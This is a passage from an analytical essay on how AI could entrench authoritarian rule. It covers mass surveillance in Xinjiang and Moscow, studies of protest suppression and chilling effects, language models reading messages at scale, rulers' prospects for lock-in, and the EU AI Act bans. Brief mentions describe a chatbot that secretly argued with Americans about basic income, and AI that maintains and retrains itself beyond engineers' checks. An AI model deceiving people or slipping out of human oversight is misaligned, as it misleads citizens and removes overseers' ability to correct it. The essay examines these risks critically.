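Yet the same official said that he and his colleagues later slackened. When the platform lost track of someone, they asked the villager whether he had been working in his fields, and when he said yes, they reported that all was well. The official wasn't sure whether they did this out of conscience or tiredness. The people a ruler depends on had begun to neglect their orders, but only after hundreds of thousands of people had passed through the camps.

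Xinjiang is the strongest evidence for premise 3. The government detained people in order to change their beliefs, restricted religion and allowed no independent court or newspaper to object, which goes well beyond authoritarian rule as Linz defined it. Officials also used the platform to choose Uyghurs for schemes that moved them, often under coercion, to factories elsewhere in China, so the platform helped direct people's lives as well as restrict them. Xinjiang supports premise 4 much less, because the platform produced lists, but party leaders set the goals and police officers carried out the arrests.

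### Moscow's metro

A similar chain operates on a smaller scale in Moscow. Sania and colleagues treat Sfera as the metro's face-payment system, but news reports usually call that service Face Pay and use Sfera for the cameras that compare passengers with police lists. If the news reports are right, a passenger who pays with a card avoids Face Pay, but the cameras still scan her face.

By 2022 the authorities had used Sfera to detain 141 people over protests. Many Muscovites who had demonstrated in the past said police arrested them just before major public holidays, when no protest had begun. A 2022 Russian law restricts the handling of biometric data but exempts the police and security services, who are the most likely to misuse the system.

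Nikolay Glukhin's case shows that even a small protest can lead police to identify and arrest someone. In August 2019 he rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the police had used facial recognition and had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

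A count of 141 is tiny in a city of about 13 million, although it includes only known cases. If the system keeps many people at home, it does so mainly through fear, which arrest counts can't measure.

### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is "AI-tocracy", which the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman published in 2023. They combined news reports of about 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with nearly three million government procurement contracts. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras.

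That pattern alone would not show whether the cameras worked. Areas with more unrest buy more cameras, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras caused protests. To avoid this problem, the economists compared how unrest changed with the weather. People protest less in bad weather, which has no obvious direct effect on how well police can watch a crowd. Good protest weather was followed by noticeably more unrest in areas that had bought little facial recognition, and by a smaller increase in areas that had bought a lot.

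The companies that won the contracts also developed more new software, some of it for private customers. So unrest led to purchases, which helped suppress later unrest and funded improvements to the technology.

The method cannot fully separate the effect of facial recognition from that of other measures, which the economists partly acknowledge by saying that they cannot estimate the technology's effect directly. An area that buys cameras after a riot may also hire more police, pay off the ringleaders or pressure local journalists. Any of these could reduce unrest in good weather, and pressure on journalists would reduce the number of reported protests even if the true number stayed the same. The study is therefore better evidence that cameras and such measures together reduce unrest than that facial recognition alone does.

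Later work by the same four economists extends the first half of the finding to other countries but does not retest the weather result. It finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. An earlier study by Xu Xu, based on the staggered introduction of digital surveillance across Chinese counties, is broadly consistent with these findings. Counties that got it arrested more activists and spent less on public services, perhaps because a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

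People could still protest under this surveillance, but it made taking part much riskier. In November 2022, people in several of China's most closely watched cities demonstrated against pandemic restrictions, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. Police then traced participants through their phones.

### What people stop reading and saying

People sometimes give up lawful activities because somebody may be watching, which researchers call a chilling effect. Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013, which revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave researchers a chance to measure this effect. Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, which were legal to read and which nobody had been punished for reading. Monthly views had risen to about 3 million, then fell to about 2.2 million within two months of the leaks.

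The size of that fall is uncertain. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism, in which case some of the fall was a return to normal. But Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that after the leaks, people in 11 countries also searched Google less for terms that independent raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

These studies measured reactions in countries where the risk of punishment was very low. Former residents of Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance on the phone. One man said people were frightened partly because nobody knew which apps or websites counted as unlawful.

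Fear doesn't always spread beyond the people a government punishes. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel studied Saudis imprisoned for their posts on Twitter. After their release, the prisoners mostly stopped criticising the government, but their followers kept criticising it, and public interest in the prisoners' causes rose. Visible repression can evidently attract attention as well as frighten people, whereas surveillance that leads to a refused job or a quiet visit creates no public victim for others to support.

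The harm from years of surveillance can also continue after the surveillance ends. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring parts of East Germany where the Stasi had employed different numbers of informers. Decades later, people in the more heavily watched places trusted one another less and earned less. This distrust could make it harder to organise opposition, even among people who no longer fear surveillance, though the researchers didn't test this.

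### Surveillance in democracies

Democratic governments use many of the same tools. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (October 2026) covers facial recognition, the extraction of data from phones, spyware, social media monitoring and mass interception of communications. Its examples include facial recognition at protests in Brazil and the United Kingdom, and spyware in Poland and Greece. Privacy International concludes that such technology is having a chilling effect in both democracies and autocracies.

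It campaigns against surveillance and chose its cases to document abuses, so they can't show how often democratic governments misuse these tools. The cases do establish that the tools are in use and that elections alone do not prevent abuse. Unlike someone in Xinjiang, a Greek journalist who finds spyware on his phone can publish the fact, go to court and vote against the government.

In the United States, agencies can also buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Many free phone apps send the user's location to advertising companies, which sell it to brokers. The records carry an advertising number instead of a name, but this protects people very little. A phone that is usually at one address at night and another during weekdays usually belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second. In a 2013 study of phone records from 1.5 million people, four approximate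 times and places were enough to single out 95% of the people.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that immigration and border agencies were buying such data to find people who had entered the country illegally. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA confirmed that it bought some records of Americans' internet use. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence had already warned that commercial data covered nearly everyone. The panel observed that the government could never have made billions of people carry tracking devices, but that people now carried phones that tracked them without the government's involvement.

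The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of location records from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't apply to data anyone can buy. The argument has some logic, since a private detective could buy the same records, but the warrant requirement exists because the state, unlike a detective, can arrest people.

### What language models add

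For most of history, collecting information was easier than reading it. Ball (2026) writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that when the NSA had to justify its bulk collection of phone records to Congress, it could cite only one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. The agency had far more data than its analysts could use.

Language models could make it much cheaper for a government to read everyone's messages. As a rough calculation, suppose each of a million city residents writes 2,000 words of messages a day. A person reading 250 words a minute could read 60 residents' messages in an eight-hour shift, so the government would need almost 17,000 readers. That is one for every 60 residents, about the ratio of Stasi employees and informers to East Germans. The same messages come to about 2.7 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.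 At 10 cents per million tokens, roughly what small commercial models cost in 2025, a model could read them all for $270 a day.

Models can also infer things that people never state. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave several models comments from 520 Reddit users and asked for personal details such as where each person lived. GPT-4 was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre at junctions. A keyword search would not have flagged the comment, but the model correctly guessed that the commuter lived in Melbourne.

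Ball imagines how an American government might combine these abilities. In his scenario, agencies match protesters' anonymous accounts with data they have bought, hundreds of AI-run FBI personas join private chat groups to learn where people will meet, and facial recognition and licence-plate networks like Flock Safety's identify the organisers on the day. He says the technology already exists and is in widespread use. Agencies do buy the data and police do use the cameras, but the combined system and the FBI personas are hypothetical, as Ball makes clear.

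In his scenario, the surveillance would also have limits. A model can read only what the government can collect, so reading encrypted groups would require deceiving a member or breaking into a phone. The model would also produce false matches, and in a large city even a small error rate would make suspects of many innocent people. Courts could forbid the purchases and the infiltration, but only if someone found out in time to sue.

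The change would be larger in states that already have the data and have no courts to restrain them. Xinjiang's platform sent out more missions than its officers could investigate properly, which let tired or reluctant officials cheat. A government could instead have an AI call each household, ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with the location of the family's phones. It would then no longer have to rely on an official's report that a missing villager had been working in his fields.

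## Whether one centre could control a society, and for how long

In 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials reported grain harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took its share based on the reported figures, and by most estimates tens of millions of people starved over the next few years. Few if any failures of central planning have been worse, but the Communist Party is still in power. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper on how dictators make such mistakes, mentions the Great Leap as a disaster that the regime survived.

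The manifesto describes central control as both doomed to fail and totalitarian, and the case resolves most of that tension. The manifesto uses "control" to mean both running a society well, by growing enough food, curing the sick and giving people lives they want, and keeping it down, by stopping anyone from removing the ruler or defying him on the things he cares about. A government can run a society badly for decades and still keep it down, and the manifesto's arguments about complexity are nearly all about running it well.

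### Why steering from one centre goes wrong

Helbing and his co-authors argued in Scientific American that society's complexity grows faster than the amount of data, which grows faster than anyone's ability to process it, and that networks can carry only a limited amount. A central system therefore misses more and more of what is happening, much of it local. They gave examples of well-meant measures with unforeseen effects. During the 2009 swine flu epidemic, everyone in Germany was encouraged to get vaccinated, and some people who got the vaccine developed narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. Health insurers that hand out fitness bracelets might reduce heart disease but end up paying for more hip operations.

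Larger societies are more complex in the sense that possible connections grow much faster than the population. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people can form 499,500. But a planner doesn't have to follow every pair. A government can set a sensible speed limit without knowing where anyone is driving. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a better reason to doubt central control, which is that the centre may not be able to get the particular facts a decision depends on.

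In a 1945 essay, Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among people who know something about their own time and place, such as a shipping agent who knows of a half-empty freighter. Statistics lose these details because compiling them means adding together things that differ. Prices let people benefit from one another's knowledge without a centre to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and tin users economise, although hardly any of them have heard of the mine.

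The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* adds that AI models, like prices and official statistics, are simplifications. Developers who train a model to do well on average accept that it will do worse in rare situations, and its output may not show that a situation is rare. These situations include the crises in which a government most needs to be right.

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, made a similar point in general terms in 1956. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. Suppose a ministry faces 100 kinds of local problem, each needing its own remedy, but has only ten remedies. At best it can reduce the 100 possible outcomes to ten (100 divided by 10), but it wants only one.

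The ministry can improve on this by finding more remedies, which the manifesto predicts a central system will be bad at. It can also reduce the number of problems. A curfew keeps people at home whatever their reasons for going out at night, so the police don't have to understand those reasons. A government that bans private firms, clubs and independent newspapers has less variety to deal with. The bans will probably make the country poorer but easier to control. Ashby's law supports the prediction that a centre will run a complex society badly, and also suggests why a ruler who can't manage diversity might try to suppress it.

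The manifesto's last argument is that nobody can determine the best goal for a society, which could be to maximise income or sustainability, power or peace, happiness or life expectancy. More computing power doesn't help. Suppose one plan would make people 10% richer than another but shorten their lives by a year. A better AI could predict these effects more accurately, but it could not determine how much income a year of life is worth. Democracies face the same question in every budget, but they can change their answer after an election and let towns make different choices.

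Helbing and his colleagues also expected that steering a society by one goal would cause more conflict and serious instability, as in the financial system. This is plausible, because people who lose out under the official goal have no accepted way to argue for another, but the manifesto contains no real evidence for it. And a ruler who only wants to stay in power avoids the problem of choosing a goal, because he already has one and doesn't have to show that it is right.

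### Does AI favour the centre?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could turn the concentration of information, once the main handicap of authoritarian regimes, into their "decisive advantage". He writes that dictatorships fell behind in the 20th century partly because nobody could process all the information fast enough in one place. Machine learning works better with more data, so a government that puts everything about a billion people into one database should get better algorithms than a country that respects privacy and has partial data on a million.

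His best example is a government that orders everyone to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical records. People can't falsify their DNA, and recording it doesn't change it, so a bigger database would be better for medical research. Language models have strengthened his case since 2018, because they can read reports in ordinary words and keep some of the local detail that statistics lose. If every lorry driver told an app which roads flood after rain, a central system could now use all of their reports.

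But officials often have a reason to lie about harvests, whereas lorry drivers have none to lie about floods. *Spirals of Delusion*, by the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace, disputes the idea that AI gives autocrats an advantage. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) summarises their reasoning. When figures affect officials' careers, the officials manipulate them, and a model trained on the results learns the manipulation. Its errors can then reinforce themselves, especially where few people can criticise the government openly. A computer in Beijing in 1958 could have calculated every village's grain quota without error, but the quotas would still have been wrong because the harvest figures were false.

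A ruler could use AI to catch the lies, since satellite pictures of fields are harder to fake than reports. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes Zero Trust, a system that China tried on its own officials. It compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The software seems to have worked, but the state still needed the officials it had caught, and local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

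Citizens hide things as well. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested how this affects automated censorship, using 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and a model that a Chinese social media company had used to score posts for political sensitivity. According to his results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI identified posts to censor less accurately the more censorship and repression there had been, and the drop was larger in times of crisis. People who have censored themselves for years don't write the dangerous posts a model could learn from, so the model doesn't recognise such posts when people start writing them in a crisis.

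According to Farrell, adding more of the same data hardly helped, but accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, where the Chinese government could not censor them. Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments secretly depend on freer countries for accurate information.

Yang repeated the argument in a later conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. But the problem is probably smaller for censors now, because many language models learn from text from all over the world, which already includes much of the uncensored language that Yang had to add. It remains serious for a ruler who wants to know what people think, because no model can learn opinions that nobody expresses anywhere. It hardly affects facial recognition, because people can't censor their faces. The "AI-tocracy" study, which found less unrest in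 Chinese areas that had bought more facial recognition, concluded that "AI innovation entrenches the regime", as ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control* reports.

A ruler who doesn't know what his people think may still be fairly safe, because they don't know what one another think either. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) models a regime so repressive that neither the dictator nor the opposition knows how popular he is. He has to decide whether to mobilise against a threat that may not exist, while his opponents have to decide whether to risk their lives in a protest that nobody else may join. The Great Leap famine was a disaster because the centre lacked accurate information, but it might have been more dangerous to the party if hungry villagers had known how many others were starving.

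### Finding 1,000 organisers among 10 million people

A ruler who can't learn what everybody thinks might instead try to find the few people who could lead a revolt. The political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI can't solve this problem either, because moving the risk threshold only trades false positives (innocent people flagged) for false negatives (real threats missed). They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

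Suppose that 1,000 of a region's 10 million people are organising opposition, and that a detector flags 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 organisers and 99,990 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be an organiser. The share is this low, even though the detector is quite accurate, because other people outnumber organisers by about 10,000 to one.

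| Method | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Organisers as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| A stricter threshold (70%, 0.1%) | 700 | 9,999 | 6.5% |
| The first detector, then an equally good independent check | 903 | 1,000 | 47% |
| The same, then a third independent check | 857 | 10 | 99% |
| The first detector, then a check that repeats a fifth of its false alarms | 903 | 19,998 | 4.3% |

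With the stricter threshold, the police have far fewer people to investigate, but they miss 300 organisers instead of 50. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this dilemma and say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, and that the perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

No method would be perfect, but the third and fourth rows show that a second or third source of evidence can greatly change the result. Each further check misses 5% of the organisers who have got that far, but removes 99% of the remaining false alarms. Three such checks would give the police a list of 867 people, only ten of them listed by mistake.

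That result depends on the errors being independent, and they rarely would be. A journalist who interviews dissidents has suspicious contacts, reads forbidden websites and goes to places where protests happen. If one check uses her calls and the next uses her location, both are likely to flag her for the same innocent reason. In the last row, the second check also flags one in five of the people wrongly flagged by the first, instead of one in a hundred, and most of the improvement disappears. Checks on quite different evidence, such as bank transfers or an undercover conversation, would probably share fewer mistakes, but they cost more and take longer.

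A government could also set a different threshold for each response. It could slow the internet connections of the 100,000 people on the first list, send officers to question the most suspicious 10,000, and arrest only those who failed further checks. Innocent people would tolerate a slow connection more readily than prison, so mistakes would cause less backlash. Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument is more convincing for automated arrests than for these milder measures.

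Some rulers accept the false positives. Stalin's secret police arrested about 1.5 million people in 1937 and 1938, nearly 1% of the Soviet population and about the share that the first detector flags. Very few of them can have been plotting against him. The arrests did great damage, including to the army's leadership shortly before the German invasion, but Stalin stayed in power. The police in Xinjiang also treated mass detention of innocent people as acceptable.

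Harari describes a smaller error of this kind. In 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted "Good morning!" in Arabic beside a picture of a bulldozer. Facebook's software translated this as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the mistake. Harari tells the story while arguing that such technology lets surprisingly few soldiers control about 2.5 million people in the West Bank. A government can evidently keep effective control despite bad translations, especially when the people affected can't vote for it.

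Anastasopoulos and Lian raise two other difficulties that would persist even with better detectors. The first is that people adapt by leaving their phones at home or writing in code, so a model trained on last year's dissidents relies on outdated signs. Evasion is risky, though, because leaving a phone at home is unusual enough to be a warning sign. The second difficulty is that officials distort the data, hiding incidents when the centre wants stability and inventing threats when it wants vigilance.

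### The blank-paper protests

China is Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of a government struggling with these errors. Since March 2022 it has required major platforms to file details of their recommendation systems in a national algorithm registry if the systems can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The companies must also assess their own systems and update the filing when the systems change. In August 2022 the internet regulator publicised the first filings, from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

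The registry is a step towards central control because a regulator can inspect many companies' settings and review major changes, even though each company still builds and runs its own system. It is better evidence of this than of what Anastasopoulos and Lian see in it, which is part of a continual struggle over how much error the regime can tolerate. The filings concern software that recommends posts and videos, not police systems that predict who is dangerous, so they are weak evidence of how many false arrests Beijing will accept.

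The government's pandemic controls fit their argument better. A health code on each person's phone turned green, yellow or red, and the colour could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. Some people got red codes and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. People also learned that a red code might have nothing to do with their health when, in 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

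That November, crowds in several cities protested against the lockdowns. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without words that a filter could detect. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the controls so far. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and abrupt loosening "threshold whiplash".

The protests were probably not the only cause, because the controls were also straining the economy and local governments, and the virus was by then spreading very fast. Prediction would have been little use against the protests. Suppose 2 million of the 10 million people in the earlier example were angry enough to support a protest. The first detector would flag 1.9 million of them and only 80,000 others. Although 96% of its flags would be right, the police would have no way of arresting everyone it flagged.

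The episode also illustrates the difference between running a society and suppressing dissent. The government had to abandon, with little preparation, a policy it had defended for nearly three years. It then suppressed the memory of the protests, punished some participants and remained in power. A commenter on Farrell's article made a similar argument about China less than a year after the events of 2022. He wrote that the party has ruled since 1949 with informants and reports from local officials instead of good data on public opinion. Following the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, he attributed its survival to a cohesive elite and close ties between the party and the army.

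After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to find women who weren't covering their hair, but many women kept defying the rule. The cameras also didn't prevent an uprising in January 2026, when, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The regime survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot. It used live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

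Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because rulers still rely on people who can shirk, defect or disobey. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* attributes the Chinese Communist Party's control to a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, as well as to digital tools. Until machines can replace all these people, the centre depends more on their loyalty than on how well it predicts.

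### What has ended totalitarian regimes

A ruler who controls a society now may lose control later. Hitler's regime lasted just over 12 years and Pol Pot's in Cambodia less than four, and both ended in military defeat. Stalin's terror eased soon after he died in 1953. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people resume fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy, although the party kept its monopoly on power. Crowds brought down the governments of East Germany and Romania in 1989, by which time many Communist officials had stopped believing in the system.

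80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* names war, resistance and failed succession as the typical causes of a totalitarian regime's end. *Stable totalitarianism*, an introduction to the subject, lists outside forces, internal resistance and "value drift", a gradual change in what the regime and its people believe. Together they give four causes: failed succession, revolt, defeat by outside forces and loss of belief.

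The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or have merely been unlucky. In an extract from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" (published 2008), posted on the blog Econlib in 2005, he argued that how long they last depends mainly on succession. A regime needs each new leader to believe in it as firmly as the last. But as long as freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to demoralising influences from outside or cut them off and risk falling behind economically and militarily.

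North Korea is a partial exception. It has lasted since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, while remaining closed and very poor. The regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. But China has protected it, and it later built nuclear weapons, so it could deter an invasion without being well run.

This is also how a centre that runs a society badly can lose control of it. According to the manifesto, suppressing diversity makes a society less able to cope with shocks, which is why totalitarian regimes often end up in conflict with their neighbours. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* gives a more precise mechanism. Repression reduces the immediate danger to a dictator but makes losing power worse for him. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, gets worse advice and becomes more likely to make a disastrous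 decision, such as starting a war he loses. But if no rival is strong enough to defeat him and no better-run country exists for his officials to envy, he can make such mistakes for much longer.

### How AI might remove each cause

A regime or a set of values is locked in when it can no longer be changed from inside or outside. In a 2022 report, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could make lock-in technically possible for the first time. They argued that a government could store a detailed description of its goals and build AI systems that pursued them competently for millions of years or more. They claimed only that this could happen, not that it will.

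Copying is central to the argument that one centre could keep control for a long time. A human successor interprets the founder's wishes in his own way, and the next successor drifts a little further, but a government can use copies of a digital record to correct errors in it. Suppose it keeps three copies of a file and regularly restores any copy that differs from the other two. If each has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, two or more will be corrupted at once only about 0.03% of the time. With seven copies, a majority would be corrupted about once in three million checks. The government could use the same method to preserve the AI that interprets the file, and restart an old copy whenever it suspected that a newer one had drifted.

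An AI could then carry on a dead ruler's policies without an heir who believed in them. Medicine might also postpone the problem of succession. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI research to make drastically longer healthy lives possible, and dictators would presumably be among the first to get the treatments. Longer life alone would not keep a dictator in power, because even one who doesn't age could go mad or lose his allies.

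Interpretation is the weak point, because a perfect copy of a constitution doesn't settle how to apply it to an invention its writers never imagined. A stored AI could answer, but the question would be far outside its training, and developers can't yet be sure how a model will behave in such cases. A very specific goal might lead the regime into disaster when circumstances changed. A vague one, such as keeping the party in power, would be easier to adapt but would let the regime's other values change, so less of the founder's society would be locked in.

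Automated police and soldiers would make revolt less of a threat to rulers, and would also make coups easier. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who writes that people have limits to how inhumane they will be but that AI-enabled autocracies "would not have such limits". If that is right, Iran's rulers could one day repeat the killings of January 2026 without worrying whether the gunmen would obey.

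Gunitsky, writing with the security expert Bruce Schneier, thinks the ruler would only replace one group of dangerous subordinates with another. AI systems need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and a dictator can't judge such technical work. Gunitsky calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose their successors. The engineers could delay an alert by a few hours or make a camera network fail on the day of a coup.

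Russia already gives IT workers special treatment. When they began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government deferred their conscription and subsidised their mortgages. Dictatorships that can't build advanced AI also depend on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 a US export order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the US government lifted the controls on 30 June.

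Gunitsky's objection is strong for now, but it would become much weaker if AI could maintain and retrain itself. He says one prominent researcher told him this would happen soon. With such AI, the ruler would have no engineers to check on the system, and he could lock in his own goals only if it kept obeying him. Harari assumed in 2018 that AI will probably always obey its masters.

A regime could remove the threat of defeat only by becoming much stronger than every other country or by ruling the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, a country with a two-year lead would have weapons about 20 years more advanced than its rivals'. They think institutions would struggle to keep up, so other governments might have little time to respond.

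A twenty-year lead is a large advantage, but countries with old nuclear weapons can still deter those with newer ones. Spying could also shrink the lead, and factories take time to build even if designs come quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to be uneven, and to speed up less where research needs slow or expensive experiments. A regime that ruled only part of the world would keep facing Caplan's dilemma, because its future leaders could see how other people lived.

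Loss of belief would matter less if AI did most of the government's work, because AI could keep following orders whatever people believed, and citizens without power could not threaten the government. An AI that taught every child might also preserve belief. But nobody has shown that education alone can do this for centuries, and Soviet schools taught more than two generations of pupils without preventing the loss of belief.

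Centralisation also creates a weakness. The manifesto predicted that criminals, terrorists or extremists would sooner or later seize any system powerful enough to steer a society, and noted that hackers had already got into the Pentagon and the White House. If one AI controlled everything, whoever broke into it could quickly take over the country. The ruler would lose power, but the totalitarian system might survive because the intruder might keep it.

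### How likely is a permanent regime?

A regime would need to remove nearly all the causes of its possible collapse to last a very long time. Suppose it has a 2% chance of falling in any year, with succession, revolt, defeat and loss of belief each contributing half a percentage point. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.98<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 600 million. If AI removed three of the causes, the remaining 0.5% a year would still leave only a 0.7% chance. For an even chance of lasting that long, the total risk would have to fall below 0.07% a year.

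As with failures of benefit systems, though, uncertainty about the yearly risk of collapse changes the estimate. If there is a 1% chance that AI can reduce that risk to practically nothing, a totalitarian regime has at least a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years, however quickly Hitler's and Pol Pot's regimes fell. Estimates of permanent totalitarianism therefore depend mostly on guesses about what technology will be able to do and whether a totalitarian regime will get it in time.

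Caplan (Econlib, 2008) put a 5% chance on a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours used a "highly simplified calculation" to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, and says it is very uncertain about this. The two estimates may not describe quite the same event, and neither comes from data that could settle the matter. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, admits in *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes) that his main discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy".

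Still, a 1% chance would be far too high for an outcome this bad, and some attempts to avoid other catastrophes could increase it. Caplan warned that turning to world government for protection against global risks may lead to something worse. A world government would face no danger of defeat by another country, and its future leaders would have no freer society to compare their own with. *Stable totalitarianism* raises a similar concern about global cooperation that relies on monitoring. International inspections of large data centres would fall far short of world government, but Caplan's argument is a good reason to keep the inspectors' powers narrow and to let countries withdraw.

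## Legal limits on scoring, surveillance and manipulation

According to premise 5, institutional choices decide which path a society takes. The most direct choice is to outlaw the feared uses of AI. How well such a law works depends on whether it applies to the state as well as companies, who can enforce it, and whether it would last under a government that wanted to remove it.

### What the European Union bans

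The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a list of practices. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) recounts that the list grew during the negotiations. Four of the bans closely match fears in the manifesto.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that noticeably impair people's ability to make an informed decision | Cases where significant harm is unlikely |
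| Social scoring | Rating people over time on their behaviour or character, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did | Proportionate scores used in the context the data came from |
| Crime prediction | Estimating the risk that a person will offend from profiling or personality traits alone | Support for a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
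| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Identifying people at a distance as they pass | Searches for certain victims, missing people and suspects, and preventing attacks or imminent threats to life |

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring is well targeted. It would cover a score like Meritown's, in which petitioning the government or playing cards at work could move a person towards the grade that police monitored. The Commission's first draft applied only to public authorities, but the final Act also covers companies. China's court blacklist might be legal under the Act, because it lists people who disobeyed a ruling and is not an AI's assessment of their character.

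The ban on manipulation is much harder to apply to politics. It is better suited to fraud, such as an AI that tricks pensioners out of their savings. The chatbot that secretly argued with Americans about basic income was certainly deceptive, but a regulator would also have to prove that it materially distorted people's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. The company could reply that changing someone's opinion about a policy harms nobody.

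The word "alone" weakens the ban on crime prediction, because the ban covers only predictions based on profiling alone. Police break the law if they rank residents solely by personality and family background. The ranking may be legal if they also use a verifiable fact about a recent burglary, even if it still depends mostly on the profile.

Police need approval from a court or an independent authority to use live facial recognition. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the request is rejected. The exception for suspects covers only listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, which reproduces the text of the law. Police can use any of the exceptions only if their national parliament has passed a law allowing it; otherwise the full ban applies.

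The AI Act treats facial recognition on recorded footage as high-risk, which means it is legal under conditions. In March 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The offence was too minor to justify live recognition under the Act, but police could compare still images with a database, and lawyers disagreed about whether this counted as live. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June. The police later said they would not act against them, probably more because of the size of the crowd than because of the Act.

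### Exemptions, fines and delays

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force can't escape the bans by calling its work national security, because a system also used for ordinary policing is not used exclusively for national security. But an intelligence agency would decide for itself, usually in secret, whether its systems qualify.

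Denmark and Ireland are also largely exempt from the bans on certain police uses of AI, because they have opt-outs from EU policing law. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these bans are based on the EU's data protection powers, while the others are internal-market rules.

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3% (Taylor Wessing, *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act*, 2025). The bans also apply to public authorities, but each country decides whether, and how much, its own authorities can be fined.

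There is hardly any evidence yet of how well the bans work. According to the law firm Freshfields, they took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines two days later. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports no formal enforcement action by April 2026 and says that national authorities would not get their powers to check compliance and issue fines until that August.

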